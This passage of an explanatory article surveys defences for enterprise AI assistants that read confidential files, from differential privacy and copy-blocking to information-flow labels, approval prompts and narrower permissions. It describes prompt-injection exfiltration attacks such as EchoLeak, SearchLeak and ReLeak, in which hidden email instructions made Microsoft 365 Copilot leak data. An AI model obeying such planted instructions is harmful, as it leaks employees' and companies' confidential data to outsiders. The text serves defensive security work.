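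The operator also needs access to the model's token scores, so Song and colleagues could test the method only on an open model. Their decoy fields protected against GRASP far better, with little measured loss of usefulness.

Noise can come with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. In its usual form, adding or removing one document can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.01, that factor is 1.01, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the document. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that privacy-aware decoding made the model's text break down at ε values of 0.01 to 0.05. Another system cited by the survey answers hundreds of queries at ε of about 10, where the factor is roughly 22,000. An operator therefore needs to know the value of ε before relying on the guarantee.

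Blocking exact copies is easier but leaves the facts exposed. The survey's experiment used a guard that removed any sequence of eight words or tokens matching a protected document. Without controls, models had copied 20-token passages in 64% to 89% of cases. The guard reduced this to zero, but an attacker who adapted over three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. Blocking copies is therefore sensible for a publisher worried about copied chapters, but it protects personnel files poorly.

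### Limiting what a planted instruction can do

An operator can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. One approach keeps retrieved text away from the model that chooses the actions. If the HR adviser asks for an employee's total sick days, a planning model sees only her request and writes the steps: find the records, add up the days, show the total. A second model reads the records and returns the numbers, but it has no tools.

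A planted email could make the reading model return a wrong number, but it couldn't add a step that sends the file to an outsider. This design works well when the request determines the steps in advance, but badly for a request such as "deal with the supplier's email", because the assistant has to read the email to find out what to do.

*Protection Is Not One Event* cites a related design by Cherubin and Paverd that prevents the answering model from processing the user's original prompt together with the protected sources. The survey also shows that little is known about theft under such defences. Of the 118 defence papers it covers, 47 mainly test whether a system resists manipulation or credits its sources correctly. These papers measure wrong answers, obedience to injected instructions and incorrect citations, so none of them reports an attacker recovering protected content. A low attack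 success rate on those tests doesn't show that the system kept confidential text from leaking.

Information-flow control addresses theft directly. The software labels each piece of text with its permitted readers and applies the intersection rule, so only people permitted to read everything in the prompt may read the answer. If only the HR adviser and her manager may read a personnel file, an answer based on it has at most those two readers. The software blocks any attempt to email that answer to a supplier, without having to detect the instruction that caused the attempt.

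The drawback is that labels spread. After one question about a personnel file, the software has to treat the rest of the conversation as confidential, even if the adviser's next question is about the canteen menu. She can start a new conversation, or the company can let someone remove a label, but each removal risks leaking confidential information.

A label for untrusted text has a similar drawback. If 20% of the company's chunks come from outsiders and each prompt contains five chunks, about 67% of prompts will include at least one from outside, assuming random retrieval. Disabling every tool in those prompts would make the assistant much less useful.

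A simpler control is to keep outsiders' emails out of the prompt. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that lets administrators do this in Copilot. The buyer would lose answers based on suppliers' emails, so the company might enable it for HR staff first.

Removing the channels through which data can leave affects fewer legitimate questions. The assistant can refuse to load images from outside addresses, remove links to unfamiliar sites and do without tools that send messages. Approved services also need checking, since EchoLeak relayed its request through a Microsoft service. SearchLeak seems to have relied on the same weakness. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes it as a route to one-click theft. *Attackers tricked Copilot into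 leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026), published a day earlier and apparently about the same flaw, reports that the data left through Microsoft's own search engine.

Where the assistant must be able to send something, the software can require the user's approval first. The request should show the exact recipient and the full text, because a button labelled "Send summary?" gives the user nothing to check. Users start approving requests out of habit if they see too many. Asking only when the recipient is outside the company or the text has a restricted label would keep requests rare enough for people to read them.

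### Users who are entitled to the data

The HR adviser could use the assistant to read the file of a neighbour who works in the warehouse. She has permission to open personnel files, so the filter would let her, and her question might be identical to one she asks for work. Someone who had stolen her password could do the same.

Few researchers test defences against an attacker who is an authorised user. Only 16 of the 118 papers in *Protection Is Not One Event* consider one, and only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt to the answers.

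The company can restrict which files she can read. If it has 2,000 employees and she looks after 150 of them, limiting her to those employees' files removes 92.5% of what she or a thief could read. The company can also grant access to sensitive cases for a fixed period and have a manager review unusual searches, although the logs used for that review also need protection. None of these controls prevents misuse of the files she needs for her job.

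Narrower permissions also reduce the damage from injection, because a planted instruction runs with the access of whoever asks the question. In December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, together called ReLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that each began with hidden instructions in an email the victim didn't have to open. The attacks got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection and could have stolen confidential data. Microsoft has fixed all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers. A permission filter would presumably have allowed the retrieval in each case, since Copilot was working for an employee who was allowed to see the data.
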